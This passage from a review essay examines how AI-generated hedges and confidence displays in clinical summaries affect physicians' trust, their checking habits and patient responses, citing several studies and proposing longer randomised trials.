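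In this study, showing doubt increased trust, whereas "I'm not sure, but" made Kim's participants less willing to use the system. One possible reason is that the physicians could see which parts of an outline were doubtful, while a hedge at the start of an answer casts doubt on all of it. Higher trust and faster reviews are not necessarily improvements, because the physicians may have checked the doubtful areas more efficiently or may have stopped checking the rest. To find out, researchers would need to compare how many errors the physicians caught with and without the display.

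Measuring trust is a poor substitute for measuring other outcomes. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a systematic review, describes an experiment on diagnosing strep throat remotely. Participants trusted a familiar scoring rule more than an AI system that came with figures on its performance, and higher agreement with the AI was associated with lower trust. The AI's advice was always correct, so the experiment could not show whether lower trust would have protected participants from following wrong advice.

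AI help can also make doctors more confident without making them more accurate. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), kidney specialists and obstetricians became significantly more confident, but their diagnoses did not improve significantly. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents changed their confidence in 19.2% of readings after seeing the AI's output, mostly upwards, but changed the category in only 9.7%. This study had no comparison group that read the images twice without AI.

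If doctors write as confidently as they feel, AI help could make their reports sound more certain without making them more accurate. A later AI summary would then copy the extra certainty, and checking the summary against the report would reveal no error.

### Warnings that readers see every day

Participants in the experiments by Kim, Villavicencio and Poelitz typically spent 20–25 minutes on the whole task. That is too short to show whether a doctor stops noticing a hedge after seeing it in every summary for six months.

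Experience with a system probably changes how people respond to its hedges. Poelitz and colleagues cite work by Rechkemmer and Yin in which people's acceptance of AI advice depended more on the accuracy they had observed than on the confidence the AI stated. If one in 20 hedged summaries contains an error, a doctor who checks them all will usually find nothing wrong, and may reasonably decide that checking is not worth the time. Poor placement of the hedges would be the cause, even if the doctor seemed inattentive.

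*Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI system's suggestions. The researchers did not tell them whether the system had been validated, and the paper suggests that the physicians probably assumed it had been. Stating the system's error rate clearly at the start might have made them more alert.

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* tested such statements on 175 students who classified invented tissue samples. One group was told that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, another that it was right 80% of the time, and a third received no information. The paper concludes that warning people about errors makes them less likely to pick up the AI's bias. This is encouraging for a single warning at the start, but it is weak evidence for repeating the warning on every document.

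A better test would give doctors a summariser for several months, randomly vary how often it hedged, and record how often they opened the original report. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* similarly calls for a long-term study of how confidence scores affect trainee pathologists, because young pathologists are the most likely to rely on AI too much.

### Patients reading about their own results

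The lay people in these experiments had nothing at stake. Kim and colleagues point out that people may behave differently when they look up their own symptoms. Someone who reads "cancer cannot be excluded" in a summary of their own scan might search the internet, as many of Kim's participants did after a hedge, but might also lose sleep, call the clinic or go to an emergency department.

A worried phone call could save the patient's life if the original report recommended a follow-up scan that nobody had arranged. As with extra tests, a study would need to record what the follow-up found as well as the number of calls.

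Kim, Villavicencio and Chanda scored answers to set questions, and Poelitz scored puzzle moves. None of these trials measured how AI summaries affected patient outcomes, so they cannot show whether preserving a hedge prevents a late diagnosis or an unnecessary treatment. A hospital could measure outcomes by randomly giving patients one of two accurate AI rewrites of their radiology report. One would state the radiologist's doubt in general terms, and the other would give the reason for the doubt and the next step. The hospital would compare anxiety, unplanned visits and completed follow-up between the groups. If 2% of patients missed an important scan with one version and 1% with the other, the trial would need about 2,300 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.
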